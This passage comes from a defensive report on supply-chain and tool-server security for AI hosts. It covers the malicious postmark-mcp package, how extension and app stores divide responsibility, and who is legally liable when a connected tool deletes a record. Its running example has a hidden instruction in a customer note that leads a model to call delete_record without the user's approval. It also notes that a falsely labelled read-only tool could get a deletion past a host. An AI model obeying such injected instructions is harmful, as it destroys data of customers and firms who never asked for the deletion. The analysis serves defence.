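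Koi Security, which reported the package on 25 September, estimated that about 300 organisations were using it and that it might be copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi assumed that a fifth of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, so the estimate is only an informed guess. The publisher deleted the package after Koi made contact, which stopped new installations, but existing copies kept leaking email until users removed them.

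Most of npm's reforms would not have prevented this. The publisher used their own account, so a second login step and shorter-lived tokens would have made no difference. A signed build record might have shown anyone who checked it that the package did not come from Postmark's repository.

The host could not have done much to prevent or detect this either. If the manager had used this package to email a customer, the approval prompt would have shown the correct recipient and text, and the server would have added the hidden copy after the manager approved the call. The tool's annotations could also have been accurate, since it did send an email. A functional test would have passed too, unless the tester examined the message that left the server.

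A directory review could have caught part of the problem. Anthropic requires a listed server to call its provider's own service or one the provider legitimately represents, which would have given a reviewer reason to ask about Postmark. But a user who installed the package from npm would not have used a directory.

### What pinning a version can and cannot do

Programmers protect themselves from a bad update by "pinning" a package, which means naming the exact version to install. Anyone who had pinned `postmark-mcp` to version 1.0.15 would have kept the harmless code. Without a pin, the command that starts a local server may fetch the newest version.

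A pin also has to cover everything the package depends on. The event-stream attack arrived through a dependency, and MCP servers have the same weakness. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests by the security company Corelight in which pinned servers silently pulled in new dependencies. A lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency and usually a fingerprint of its contents, prevents this if the host's installation command uses it. Majeed and colleagues point out that MCP has no equivalent of the package managers that handle this for ordinary code, so each host does it in its own way.

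Pinning also keeps old flaws in place, so people eventually have to update. Some package managers can refuse any version less than, say, a week old, in the hope that somebody else will find the problem first. A week's delay would have avoided most of the first Shai-Hulud releases, which researchers spotted within a day or two. It would have been slightly too short for `postmark-mcp`, which Koi reported after eight days, and far too short for event-stream.

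None of this works for the manager's records server, because it is remote and the manager has no copy of its code to keep. Even if a host holds back changed tool definitions, as OpenAI does, the provider could replace the program at the same address between two calls, and each host would send its next `delete_record` request to the new program.

The provider might do this to fix a security flaw for all its customers in an afternoon. It could also do what Tarr did and hand the server to someone else. If the new owner kept the address and the tool definitions, the manager's hosts would have no change to detect. With a software package, the manager could use a lockfile to keep the old owner's code, but a remote server offers only the version its current owner runs.

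## How browser extension stores and app stores divide responsibility

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as blocking advertisements or filling in passwords. Because it runs inside the browser, the browser's maker can review it before installation and limit what it does afterward. Apple and Google have similar control over the apps on their phones. A package registry has no such control, and the maker of an AI host has only part of it.

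### Permissions that the browser enforces

Every extension comes with a manifest, a file in which the developer lists the permissions the extension needs. The example in *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) lists permission to monitor network requests and to work on every website. The browser reads the manifest when the user installs the extension and grants those permissions. If the extension's code later calls a protected function that the manifest does not list, the browser blocks the call.

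A browser extension can use only the permissions declared in its manifest, so a developer who leaves one out restricts only their own extension. If the office manager's records tool were an extension with permission for just the database's website, it could not read the manager's webmail, even if someone had hidden code in it to do so. Tool annotations do not limit a tool in this way, and a provider who falsely labels `delete_record` as read-only may get a deletion past a host.

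Permissions also limit the damage if an attacker takes over an extension. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) points out that an attacker who compromises an extension's supply chain gets only the permissions the extension already had. If an update requests permissions that require a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them.

Browser extension permissions are broad. An extension that can read and change pages on a customer database's website can look up a customer or press the "delete" button. The browser limits the extension to that website but doesn't distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones within it. Many useful extensions also need access to every site. Microsoft lets Edge users allow or restrict an extension's access to particular sites while it is in use, but this only helps users who know the setting exists.

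### Store review and the Cyberhaven update

Each store reviews an extension before publishing it, mostly with software and sometimes with staff. Browsers then install new versions automatically. If an extension turns out to be harmful, the store can stop offering it, and the browser's maker can disable copies already installed.

Store review misses many extensions that break the rules. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) found that 86% of the extensions that broke the Chrome Web Store's rules closely resembled ones the store had already vetted, and that removing them took months or years. An update can also turn a trusted extension into a harmful one, as happened with the security company Cyberhaven's extension in December 2024.

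Cyberhaven's extension helps businesses stop their staff from copying confidential data into unapproved websites. On 24 December an employee followed a link in a phishing email to a genuine Google page and authorised an application called "Privacy Policy Extension", which let the attacker publish new versions of Cyberhaven's extension. According to Cyberhaven (2024), the employee's account had a second login step, but Google did not ask for it, and the attacker never obtained the password. *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024) refers to compromised credentials, but the company's technical account is more specific.

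The attacker added malicious code to a clean copy of the extension and uploaded it as version 24.10.4. It passed the store's usual review, and customers' browsers began to install it automatically. The code collected Facebook access tokens, cookies and account details, apparently to take over advertising accounts. It was active for about 25 hours, from 01:32 UTC on 25 December to 02:50 the next day. Cyberhaven's own staff discovered it after 22 hours and, Ting reports, removed the package within an hour. Browsers then automatically installed a clean version, 24.10.5.

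Permissions offered little protection because an extension that watches for copied data needs wide access to web pages from the start. Investigators cited in Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) identified more than 30 extensions besides Cyberhaven's that the same campaign may have compromised, with over 2.6 million users in total.

Cyberhaven put some of the blame on the Chrome Web Store, which it said gave developers few controls over publishing and did not let Cyberhaven sign its own extension. It planned to host the extension on its own servers and let customers decide when to install updates. That is reasonable for businesses with security staff, who could test a new version first, but most individual users would just get fixes later.

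### What Manifest V3 changed

Manifest V3 is Google's current set of rules for Chrome extensions, which it opened to developers in 2020 and phased in over several years. Google's *Manifest V3* explains that an extension can now run only the JavaScript in its own package, which the store can review. This is the most important change for security. Under the old rules, an extension could download code from a server after passing review and run it, so its developer could change what it did without submitting a new version, much as the provider of a remote MCP server can today.

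Google also changed how extensions filter web traffic. Previously, an ad blocker could inspect each request as the browser made it and block it if necessary. Now it gives the browser a list of rules to apply. An extension's background code also now runs only when needed.

Pantelaios and Kapravelos (2024), in *Manifest V3 Unveiled*, tested how much protection these changes provide. They used an automatic tool to convert 517 known malicious extensions to the new format, then ran each one in a browser. Of these, 154 (29.8%) still tried to contact a known malicious address. The number rose to 290 (56%) when the researchers altered the extensions to use a permitted feature that lets a packaged file insert an outside script into a web page.

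The first result probably makes Manifest V3 look more protective than it is. The converter could not handle every extension, and the researchers did not convert harmless ones for comparison, so some of the 70% may have failed for reasons unrelated to security. A real attacker would also repair a broken extension by hand. The second result shows what the browser would allow, but these extensions did not have to pass a new store review, which might have stopped some of them.

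Pantelaios and Kapravelos also state that Manifest V3 removed 87.8% of the programming functions linked to malicious behaviour. This seems to be a mistake, because in their own results 87.8% is the share of the 517 extensions that used one such function, `eval`, which runs text as code. Google has heavily restricted `eval`, but its *Improving security in Manifest V3* lists exceptions, such as closed-off frames and debugging extensions.

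Reviewers can miss malicious code even when all of an extension's code is in the package. *Microsoft takes down over 100 malicious Edge extensions hiding malware* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Microsoft removed 119 extensions that hid malicious code in images and fonts. People had downloaded them 2.6 million times since 2021. The Cyberhaven attacker instead included malicious code that downloaded a settings file naming the website to target. The ban covers code, and a settings file is data, so a reviewer could have read every line of the extension without learning that it targeted Facebook accounts.

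Manifest V3 therefore made one common method of attack harder and gave reviewers more to examine. No published study appears to have measured whether fewer users have installed malicious extensions as a result.

### One extension in several stores

An extension developer can publish nearly the same code for Chrome, Edge and Firefox, so a user's safety depends partly on which store they installed the extension from. This arrangement is the closest parallel to one MCP server connected to several hosts.

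Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, all ban extensions from running code fetched from a server. Trend Micro's *Google, Mozilla Crack Down on Malicious Extensions and Add-ons* reports that Mozilla banned 197 add-ons for offences that included running such code. The companies differ more in what happens after they remove an extension. Malwarebytes' *Firefox joins Chrome and Edge as sleeper extensions spy on users* describes a group of malicious extensions that all three removed from their stores. Installed copies kept running in Chrome and Edge until users uninstalled them, whereas a block by Mozilla also disables installed copies in Firefox.

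| | Chrome | Edge | Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active extensions, December 2025 | Nearly 200,000 | Under 28,000 | Under 57,000 |
| Reasons for removal | Google publishes some | Microsoft publishes none | Mozilla publishes none |
| Installed copies of a removed extension | Google disables some and leaves others running | Kept running in the Malwarebytes case | Mozilla's block disables them |

The first two rows come from *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026), which examines what happens when one store finds malware and another does not. The paper draws on 6,000 pairs of extensions in the Chrome and Edge stores, matched by a service that compares name, developer and description. In 63 of these pairs, Google had removed the Chrome version for malware and not reinstated it. Microsoft had removed the Edge version in 26 of those 63 pairs, and the other 37 Edge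 versions were still available.

Some of those 37 may have been harmless, since the Edge version can contain different code. So the researchers compared the code of the two versions and inspected the closest matches by hand. They confirmed 11 malicious extensions, with almost 134,000 users, that were still in the Edge store when the study period ended in March 2025. These extensions had stayed there for an average of 551 days after Google removed the Chrome versions.

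One of them was a free screen recorder advertised to "privacy-conscious users". Google removed it for malware on 29 August 2024. The Edge version stayed in Microsoft's store and received two updates, while its code collected users' Facebook cookies every two days and sent them to an outside server. Microsoft removed it on 16 December 2025, 474 days after Google had, because the researchers reported it. They reported seven extensions that day, and Microsoft confirmed and removed five within a day.

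That quick response suggests that Microsoft mainly lacked the information. It gave a similar explanation about ShadyPanda, a group that published harmless extensions for years and later added spyware through updates. Google had given some of them "Featured" and "Verified" status. Information Age reports that on 1 December 2025 at least five of the group's extensions, with four million users, were still collecting data. Google told SecurityWeek, for *Chrome, Edge Extensions Caught Tracking Users, Creating Backdoors*, that the malicious extensions were no longer in its store. Microsoft said that nobody had notified it and that it had since removed the extensions from its store. The two stores mostly carried different extensions from linked publishers, so the case shows a gap between the stores but not that the same extension stayed in one after the other removed it.

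Stores could share their removals with each other, as Chaudhry and colleagues recommend. A store should probably treat another store's removal as a reason to investigate, not as proof that an extension is malicious. Google has reinstated 104 extensions that it had removed for malware, and the researchers could not confirm malicious behaviour in seven of the 28 pairs they inspected.

It can also be hard to tell whether two listings are the same extension. When Google removed "Save Image as Type", which had about a million users, Okemwa's *Microsoft banned this malicious extension* reported that Microsoft had removed it from Edge more than a year earlier. TechSpot reports that the Edge extension came from a different developer and did not contain the same malicious code. Attackers can exploit this confusion. In Chaudhry and colleagues' data, 20% of malicious Chrome extensions had changed their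 developer's name, compared with 11% of all extensions.

Removing an extension from a store also does not protect everyone who already has it installed. In July 2026, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, which had more than 1.6 million downloads and contained hidden code for recording the websites people visited. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) warned that people who had already installed it were still at risk.

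### App review, sandboxes and run-time permissions

Phones have stricter limits than browsers. Apple's iOS and Google's Android run each app in a sandbox, with private storage that other apps cannot normally read. To use the phone's location, contacts or camera, an app must request access through the operating system, which asks the user. On an iPhone, the developer writes a sentence explaining why the app needs access, but iOS displays the request and enforces the user's choice. The user can later withdraw permission in the phone's settings. Android apps list their permissions in a manifest, as extensions do, but must also request the sensitive ones while running.

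Apple reviews each app and each update before it appears in the App Store. Google reviews apps for its Play store. It also scans apps on people's phones, including those installed from other sources, and can disable harmful ones. Android has long let users install apps from outside the Play store. Apple first allowed ordinary iPhone users to install apps from outside the App Store in 2024, initially only in the European Union, where a new law required it.

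If a developer offers the same app in both stores, the two companies may review it differently, but the app needs permission to read the user's contacts on either phone. The manager's AI hosts have no such shared minimum requirement, even for `delete_record`.

Once a user gives a phone app permission to read their contacts, the app can send the contacts to the developer's server, where neither Apple nor Google can observe what happens to them. The companies therefore rely on developers to describe what they do with data.

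### Privacy labels for the same app

Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label for each app since 2020, and Google introduced a similar one, called "Data safety", in 2022. The label appears on the app's store page and shows what data the app collects and why. Developers report this information themselves, as tool providers do in tool annotations.

*The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) compared the privacy labels of about 100,000 apps that were in both Apple's App Store and Google Play. For 22% of them, one label stated that the app collected data and the other that it did not. Of these apps, 58% declared collection only to Apple and 42% only to Google, so neither store consistently received the fuller account. KineMaster, a video editor with more than 400 million downloads on Google Play, declared there that it collected no data,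 but its Apple label listed location and identifiers.

Some of these differences could be legitimate, because an app's iPhone and Android versions can contain different code and the two companies' forms define their terms differently. A broader comparison cited in *PrivPRISM* (2026) found that 60% of apps reported different practices to the two stores. The 22% figure counts only disagreements about whether an app collects any data.

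Labels can also agree with each other and still be wrong, so researchers have compared them with what apps do. *PrivPRISM* cites a study of nearly 5,000 Android apps in which 81% misrepresented their data practices. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) reviews research that found tracking software, and behaviour consistent with tracking, in iPhone apps whose labels declared no data collection. On Android, researchers found that developers declared too much as well as too little. In interviews, many developers misunderstood the terms or did not know what they had to disclose, so much of the inaccuracy may come from confusion.

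Apple and Google have far more power over developers than any AI host has over tool providers, yet their privacy labels are still unreliable, which is discouraging for tool annotations. Comparing an app's privacy labels across stores at least exposes some errors, but an MCP server normally sends the same annotations to every host, so a false label on `delete_record` would not show up as a discrepancy.

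### What AI hosts can copy

How much of this a host's maker can copy depends on where the server runs.

| Safeguard | Local server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Block anything the provider did not declare | Yes, with a sandbox that limits files and network access | Only on the host's side, by holding back calls or data |
| Review the code that will run | Yes, for a fixed version | Not reliably, because the provider controls what runs at the address |
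| Ask the user again when an update needs more access | Yes | Only if the change appears in the list of tools or in the sign-in request |
| Disable the tool after a warning | Yes | Yes, by refusing to connect to the address |
| Share removals with other companies | Yes | Yes |

The extension model works fairly well for a local server. The provider could declare the folders and websites the server needs, and the host could run it in a sandbox that blocks everything else. A server for reading invoices would then be unable to open the manager's login keys. The host would have to enforce these limits, since a declaration alone doesn't restrict what the server can do.

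Unlike a browser extension, a remote server does not run its code on the host. The host can refuse to send a customer's details to the server, but after sending them, the host cannot see whether the server stores, sells or forwards them. Browsers have the same problem whenever an extension sends data to its developer, but an extension can do much of its work inside the browser, where permissions apply.

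An attack on a server is also harder to investigate. Cyberhaven could publish the malicious extension's version number and digital fingerprint, so customers could check whether they had it. If someone took over the records server for 25 hours and then restored the original program, the manager would have no file to check and would depend on the provider's logs.

Extensions are also more isolated from each other than AI tools are. The browser prevents one extension from directly reading another's data, but once `list_records` and `send_email` are connected to the same model, nothing stops data from passing between them. Strict permissions for each tool would not prevent such a leak, and neither extensions nor phones offer a ready-made rule for where data may go next.

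Sharing notices of removals and disabling dangerous tools are the easiest measures to copy, because each host already knows which addresses it connects to. If Anthropic removed a server for stealing data, OpenAI could receive a notice, investigate, and suspend existing connections in ChatGPT. The Edge study suggests that this could protect people who would otherwise remain exposed for months.

### The case against a gatekeeper

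All these safeguards give power to the company that runs the platform, and critics argue that it can use that power for its own benefit. The best-known example among extensions is Manifest V3. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and Manifest V3 restricted ad blockers. An extension could include up to 30,000 predefined filtering rules, and all the extensions in a browser could have a combined maximum of 330,000. Google said the change would improve security, privacy and speed. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that critics dispute this account, but also that about 90% of the blocking rules in EasyList, a widely used filter list, went unused in typical browsing.

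*Privacy vs. Profit* compared old and new versions of four popular ad blockers, mainly on 114 websites, and found no significant loss in their ability to block advertisements or trackers. One blocked more trackers than before. The harm that critics predicted did not appear, at least for these products at that time, but this was partly because developers worked for years on workarounds and Google raised its limits after they complained. The developers still depend on Google, whose income their products reduce. Mozilla adopted Manifest V3 in a form that protected ad blockers, so dissatisfied users could at least switch browsers.

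On phones, the main complaint is about fees. For years, Apple and Google took a standard commission of 30% on digital sales through their stores, and 15% from many smaller developers. Epic Games sued both companies, arguing that developers had no realistic alternative. Apple and Google replied that the fees pay for services such as review and security. Users benefit from those services, but that doesn't show that they cost anything like 30% of a sale.

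Review also delays honest developers, including those trying to fix a security flaw. In early 2020, Google responded to fraud in its store by suspending the publication of all paid extensions. Trend Micro reported that existing paid extensions stayed available but their developers could not update them, and that Google had set no end date for the suspension.

AI hosts could develop the same conflicts of interest. A company that sells its own assistant for managing customer records would have a reason to reject a competitor's server or attach more warnings to it. This power is limited at present because users can often add an unlisted server by its address.

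Hosts can adopt some of these protections without deciding who may publish. A browser enforces an extension's permissions regardless of who developed it, and a phone's sandbox applies even to apps from outside the official store. A host could likewise confine every local server to declared folders and ask before every permanent deletion, including deletions requested through the host maker's own tools. A small provider could then reach customers without each host's approval, and the manager would get the same prompt whether or not a records server was listed.

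## What law and contracts require of each party

The maker of a host application sets terms on who pays if a connected tool causes harm, but these terms bind only the people who accept them. If a tool deletes a customer's record from a firm's database, the customer usually has not accepted the terms and has to rely on the law.

### Where the terms pass duties on

Anthropic has terms for providers who submit a server to its directory. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) cover anyone who creates a ChatGPT app, which can be a connection to an MCP server.

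| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's security duties | Keep to the directory's standards; investigate reported vulnerabilities with reasonable care | Take reasonable security measures; tell OpenAI promptly about vulnerabilities and breaches |
| Provider's warranties | The server is lawful, follows the directory policy and comes with accurate information | The app is lawful and follows OpenAI's policies |
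| Who covers claims about the tool | The provider | The provider |
| Host maker's duties | None to monitor servers, though it may test them | Reasonable security for its own services; none to monitor apps, though it may test them |
| Cap on the host maker's liability to the provider | None in the directory terms | $100, as far as the law allows |

The third row describes an indemnity, a promise to cover somebody else's losses. Neither company limits it to cases where the provider was at fault. Suppose ChatGPT ran `delete_record` without asking and the customer sued OpenAI. Read literally, the terms would let OpenAI recover its losses from the provider of the records server, even if the provider had labelled the tool correctly. A court might not enforce the terms that broadly, and a small provider might be unable to pay.

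OpenAI's terms can also give a user the duties of a developer. They treat a custom connector as an app, even when it connects to someone else's service, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the person who adds a custom app responsible for its compliance. When the office manager copies the records server's address into ChatGPT, the firm therefore appears to accept the security duties and the indemnity for a server run by another company, which has made no promises to OpenAI.

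OpenAI's terms make users "solely responsible" for the actions they take through apps, which they use at their own risk. The terms also say OpenAI has not "developed or verified" third-party apps, although its help page for administrators says it reviewed the apps in its approved registry. Both statements can be true, but a user who relied on the review would find little support in the contract. OpenAI also requires users of its agentic features to provide suitable oversight, including reviewing actions, but a user cannot review a deletion beforehand if the host does not show it.

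Businesses accept similar terms. OpenAI holds a business customer responsible for all activity under its account. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, quotes Anthropic's user terms as telling users to make sure they have the authority to connect Claude to another service.

OpenAI also tells administrators that they must verify that a server is safe and appropriate before publishing it to their organisation. Administrators can fulfil only part of this duty. On Enterprise and education plans, they can switch off individual actions, and so publish `list_records` without `delete_record`. But administrators cannot inspect a remote server's code, and OpenAI does not alert them when an app needs another review.

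### The AI Act and written agreements

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use in hiring, education or credit decisions. Removing duplicate customer records is not one of the high-risk uses it lists. The Act calls the company responsible for a high-risk system its "provider", which is a different role from a tool provider.

A firm can take on this role without writing any software. If the manager used a general chat application to rank job applicants, the firm would have decided the system's purpose. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, says the user may then take on the provider's obligations under Article 25. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about off-the-shelf AI tools.

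According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the host's maker would have to help the firm comply, for example by disclosing known failures and giving the firm access for testing. The maker would not have this duty if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

The firm would also need a written agreement with each third party whose tools its system uses, setting out what information and help the third party will give. Article 25 exempts tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence, except general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's *Recital 89*, developers of the exempt tools should only be encouraged to document them.

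This arrangement does not suit tools that a model chooses at runtime. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a web service's owner may not know that a high-risk system is calling it. Many such services are free to use but not open source, so the exemption does not cover them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the provider's first task is to list every external action and connected system. A host's maker cannot complete that list in advance if users can add any server by its address.

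None of these requirements apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed their start date for hiring, credit and similar systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software that companies supply commercially, whether or not users pay. A desktop host is such a product. Its maker must check the third-party components it includes. If it finds a vulnerability in one, it must tell the component's maintainer, fix the problem in its own product and share any fix it develops.

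These rules would change the dispute over MCP's official development kits, because a company that built a kit into its host could not wait for the kit's maintainers to act. But according to the Act's recitals, the duty applies to components that a manufacturer integrates during design and development, so it probably does not cover a server that the manager connects later.

The Act places lighter duties on open-source developers. It does not treat open-source software as commercial if its maker earns nothing from it, and it exempts people who only contribute code to someone else's project. A "steward" is an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. It must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some vulnerabilities and incidents. The Agentic AI Foundation may count as MCP's steward. A package registry does not become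 a distributor just by hosting software.

A provider's legal duties depend heavily on where its server runs. A local server that a company sells is a product under the Act. A remote server is covered only as part of a product, and only if the product's manufacturer is responsible for developing the server and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The manager's records server comes from a different company than the host, so the Act probably doesn't cover it. A separate EU directive covers cloud services, but generally only those from medium-sized or larger companies. A small provider could therefore have product-security duties for a local version of `delete_record` but none under either law for a remote version that can delete the same customer records.

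Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. They must also tell affected users. The other main duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to DLA Piper.

It is unclear whether a successful prompt injection must be reported under the EU Cyber Resilience Act. A severe incident includes one that harms a product's ability to protect important data, which could describe a host that deletes records on a stranger's instructions. But several makers of coding hosts have refused to treat an action the user approved as a vulnerability, and a maker might also refuse when the user had set the host to act without asking. The Commission adopted guidance on the Act in July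 2026, but Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding.

### Product liability for software

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act mainly impose duties on companies. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, gives injured people a right to compensation. It expressly treats software as a product, and claimants do not have to prove carelessness. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

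The new directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the EU corrected in May. Governments have until 9 December to put it into national law, but Baird (2026) found around September that only three countries had finished and twelve had drafts. In a country that misses the deadline, a customer generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. It is also unclear when an update to older software counts as a new product.

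### One deleted record and three possible defendants

Suppose the firm is in a country that has adopted the new rules, and both the host and the records server first went on sale after 8 December 2026. An attacker hides an instruction in one customer's note. The model requests `delete_record` for another customer, the host sends the call without asking for approval, and the server deletes the record. The customer whose record was deleted wants compensation.

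| Defendant | What the customer would have to show | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Host's maker | Covered damage; a defective host; a link between the two | Whether running a destructive tool without asking is a defect |
| Tool provider | Covered damage; a defective server; a link between the two | Whether a tool that obeys a valid request can be defective |
| The firm | A broken contract, carelessness, or a breach of data protection law that caused damage | How much checking a small firm owes before it connects a tool |

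The type of damage may rule out a claim against the first two. The directive does not cover the destruction of data used for professional purposes, and a list of orders and addresses is business data. Even partly professional use probably excludes data, because the rule on data omits the word "exclusively", which appears in the exclusion for physical property used professionally. The firm cannot claim for the loss either, because only natural persons can.

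The customer would have a better case if the firm printed photo albums and the record held the only copies of family pictures. The pictures are private to the customer, but the firm uses them in its work, and no court has yet decided whether the customer's use or the firm's counts. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* suggests that there may be no material loss if the firm could restore the pictures from a backup for free.

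If losing the pictures counts as damage, a customer with a claim against the host's maker must show that the host lacked the safety a person is entitled to expect. The court has to consider how the host might be affected by other products people can be expected to use with it. This helps the customer, because hosts are designed to connect to other companies' tools. The customer could also point to other hosts that ask before every deletion.

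The maker could reply that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, and that it had documented its host's behaviour. MCP's recommendation to ask the user would not settle whether the product is defective, because a court presumes a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement, and the specification is voluntary. From December 2027, the customer might be able to rely on a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act instead.

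The maker could also argue that a prompt would have made no difference because the manager would have approved the deletion anyway. Experiments on approval prompts support both sides. In Yan's study, most people who saw every request refused the unrequested deletion, but most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through. The directive favours the customer here, because if the customer proves a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage, and the maker has to prove otherwise. An unwanted deletion is the kind of damage one would expect from a host that doesn't show approval prompts.

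The customer can also ask the court to order the maker to disclose its logs, and may benefit from a further presumption if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The maker cannot reduce its liability to the injured person by blaming the attacker or by relying on contract terms that limit it.

**The tool provider.** The records server carried out a request from an account with full rights. The customer could argue that a safe deletion tool would keep deleted records for a month or ask the user to confirm. The provider would answer, as a component maker can, that it had labelled the tool as destructive and that the fault lay in the host's design. The customer's claim would be much stronger if the provider had falsely labelled the tool as read-only.

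If the server is defective, the host's maker may also be liable for it, provided the maker authorised or consented to the connection. According to the directive's recitals, making a connection technically possible or recommending a brand is not enough. A server the manager added by address is therefore probably outside the maker's control. A server the maker had reviewed and listed is a harder case, and strict review could make the maker more likely to be liable.

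**The firm.** The firm made neither product, so the customer would have to rely on other law. For an ordinary customer record, the best claim is probably under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to protect personal data against accidental loss. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the organisation must prove its security was appropriate, although a successful attack does not by itself show that the security was inadequate. The firm would have to explain why it gave the host full rights, whether it kept backups and why it chose a host that does not ask for confirmation. The customer would still have to prove actual damage.

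If the firm pays compensation for harm caused by a missing prompt, it may struggle to recover the money from the host's maker, even though only the maker could have added the prompt. The directive's ban on limiting liability protects injured people, not businesses, so the liability limits in the maker's terms could still apply to the firm.

### United States law

No American court appears to have decided who pays when an AI host misuses a third party's tool. The customer would probably sue for negligence and would have to prove that a defendant owed a duty of care, breached that duty and caused the loss. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and courts disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property.

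The National Security Agency's 2026 guidance on MCP is not law, but it warned of excessive access and malicious tools, so it could help show what a careful company should have known. A host's maker might reply that most open-source hosts do not ask either, as Majeed and colleagues found. That defence could fail, because in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry did not carry them.

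Product liability is another possible basis for a claim. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed. That case concerned a teenager's death and did not involve a third party's tool, so it is weak support for a claim about deleted data.

Contracts matter more between the companies. OpenAI's terms require arbitration for most disputes with app developers, who can opt out within 30 days. The customer has not agreed to those terms, but a firm that connected the server as a custom app may have.

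### Proposals for dividing responsibility

Schnurr proposes that the information duties in Article 25 should apply only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider of a high-risk system about that system. Those suppliers would get the information they need from their own suppliers. This is practical because a company cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify. Schnurr also wants to prevent rules for high-risk systems from applying to ordinary web services.

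The objection is that remote tools often have no such contract, so a provider could avoid the duties by publishing an address and signing nothing, even if its tool strongly affected the system's decisions. Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless they had knowingly accepted that use. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the research series and could benefit from narrower duties, but Schnurr's conclusions are his own.

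In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could avoid an accident most cheaply should pay for it. With `delete_record`, the host could ask for confirmation, the provider could make deletions reversible, and the firm could use a read-only token. Each is fairly cheap, so a court would have to compare their costs after the damage was done. Until it ruled, each party could expect another to pay. Lawmakers could avoid this by assigning safeguards in advance, such as confirmation to the host and recovery to the provider.

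Andrea Bertolini, in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, instead proposed making a single operator strictly liable for each high-risk system. An injured person would know whom to sue, and the operator could recover the money from others. But if that operator were a small firm, it would have to pay first and then pursue much larger companies. The plan also has poor political prospects, since the European Commission withdrew its own, milder proposal for an AI liability directive in 2025. It would not help the customer in this example anyway, because tidying a customer database is not a high-risk use.

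## Controls that work whichever host is used

A tool provider or an employer can prevent or undo an unwanted deletion before a court decides who should have stopped it. The provider controls the server that carries out the deletion, and the employer can control the accounts and networks through which hosts reach that server. Neither needs to know whether a particular host shows approval prompts. But most of these measures also block or slow deletions that the office manager wants.

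### Authorisation on every request

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a host to send the token it received at sign-in with every request. If the token does not include the right to delete, the server should refuse a delete call and name the missing right, even if the host would allow the deletion.

Many providers may not use MCP's optional authorisation rules, which are based on the sign-in scheme OAuth. Hyrax (2026) cites a survey by the security company Astrix in which only 8.5% of servers used OAuth. The figure is second-hand, from Microsoft, and may include local servers, which are supposed to get their credentials another way. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, so a server that checked the user only at the start of a session now has to check every request.

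A refusal may not be final, because the host should then request a new token that adds the missing right to those it already has. The sign-in service handles this step, so the manager may see a consent page even in a host that never shows approval prompts. But once the manager agrees, the new token also covers later deletions, including any that an attacker has planted. For a firm limit, the manager needs an account without the right to delete, on a server that checks the account's rights as well as the token.

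Providers can also grant too many rights by accident. If a server's first refusal doesn't specify which rights the host needs, the host should request every right the server advertises. If those include deletion, a host that only needs to read records would get a token that can also delete them. The Model Context Protocol security guide lists this among common mistakes.

Tokens should also be short-lived and valid for only one server, as explained by WorkOS, which sells sign-in software. Someone who steals such a token cannot use it for long or on another server. These limits do not stop prompt injection, because the host sends the attacker's call with its own valid token.

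### GitHub's read-only mode

GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that removes every tool labelled as able to change something. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* describes a test call to one of the removed tools. The server responded that the tool did not exist, so the mode blocks calls as well as hiding the tools from the list. The server filters tools by `readOnlyHint`, a label that many hosts ignore. The label works here because GitHub writes both the label and the code that enforces it, although a tool wrongly labelled read-only would still be available.

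The Model Context Protocol maintainers report that about 17% of users have turned the mode on. A substantial minority will therefore accept the restriction, but the figure doesn't measure how many unwanted changes the mode has prevented. The mode places little burden on GitHub, though users have to switch it off or work by hand when they want to change something.

Users can easily apply the mode in one host and forget to apply it in another. GitHub (2025) shows people choosing tools and modes in Visual Studio Code's settings file, which has no effect on other hosts. A restricted token is more dependable. GitHub (2026) explains that with its newer "fine-grained" tokens, the server lists all its tools but GitHub's own service enforces the permissions. A read-only token of this kind therefore stays read-only in any host.

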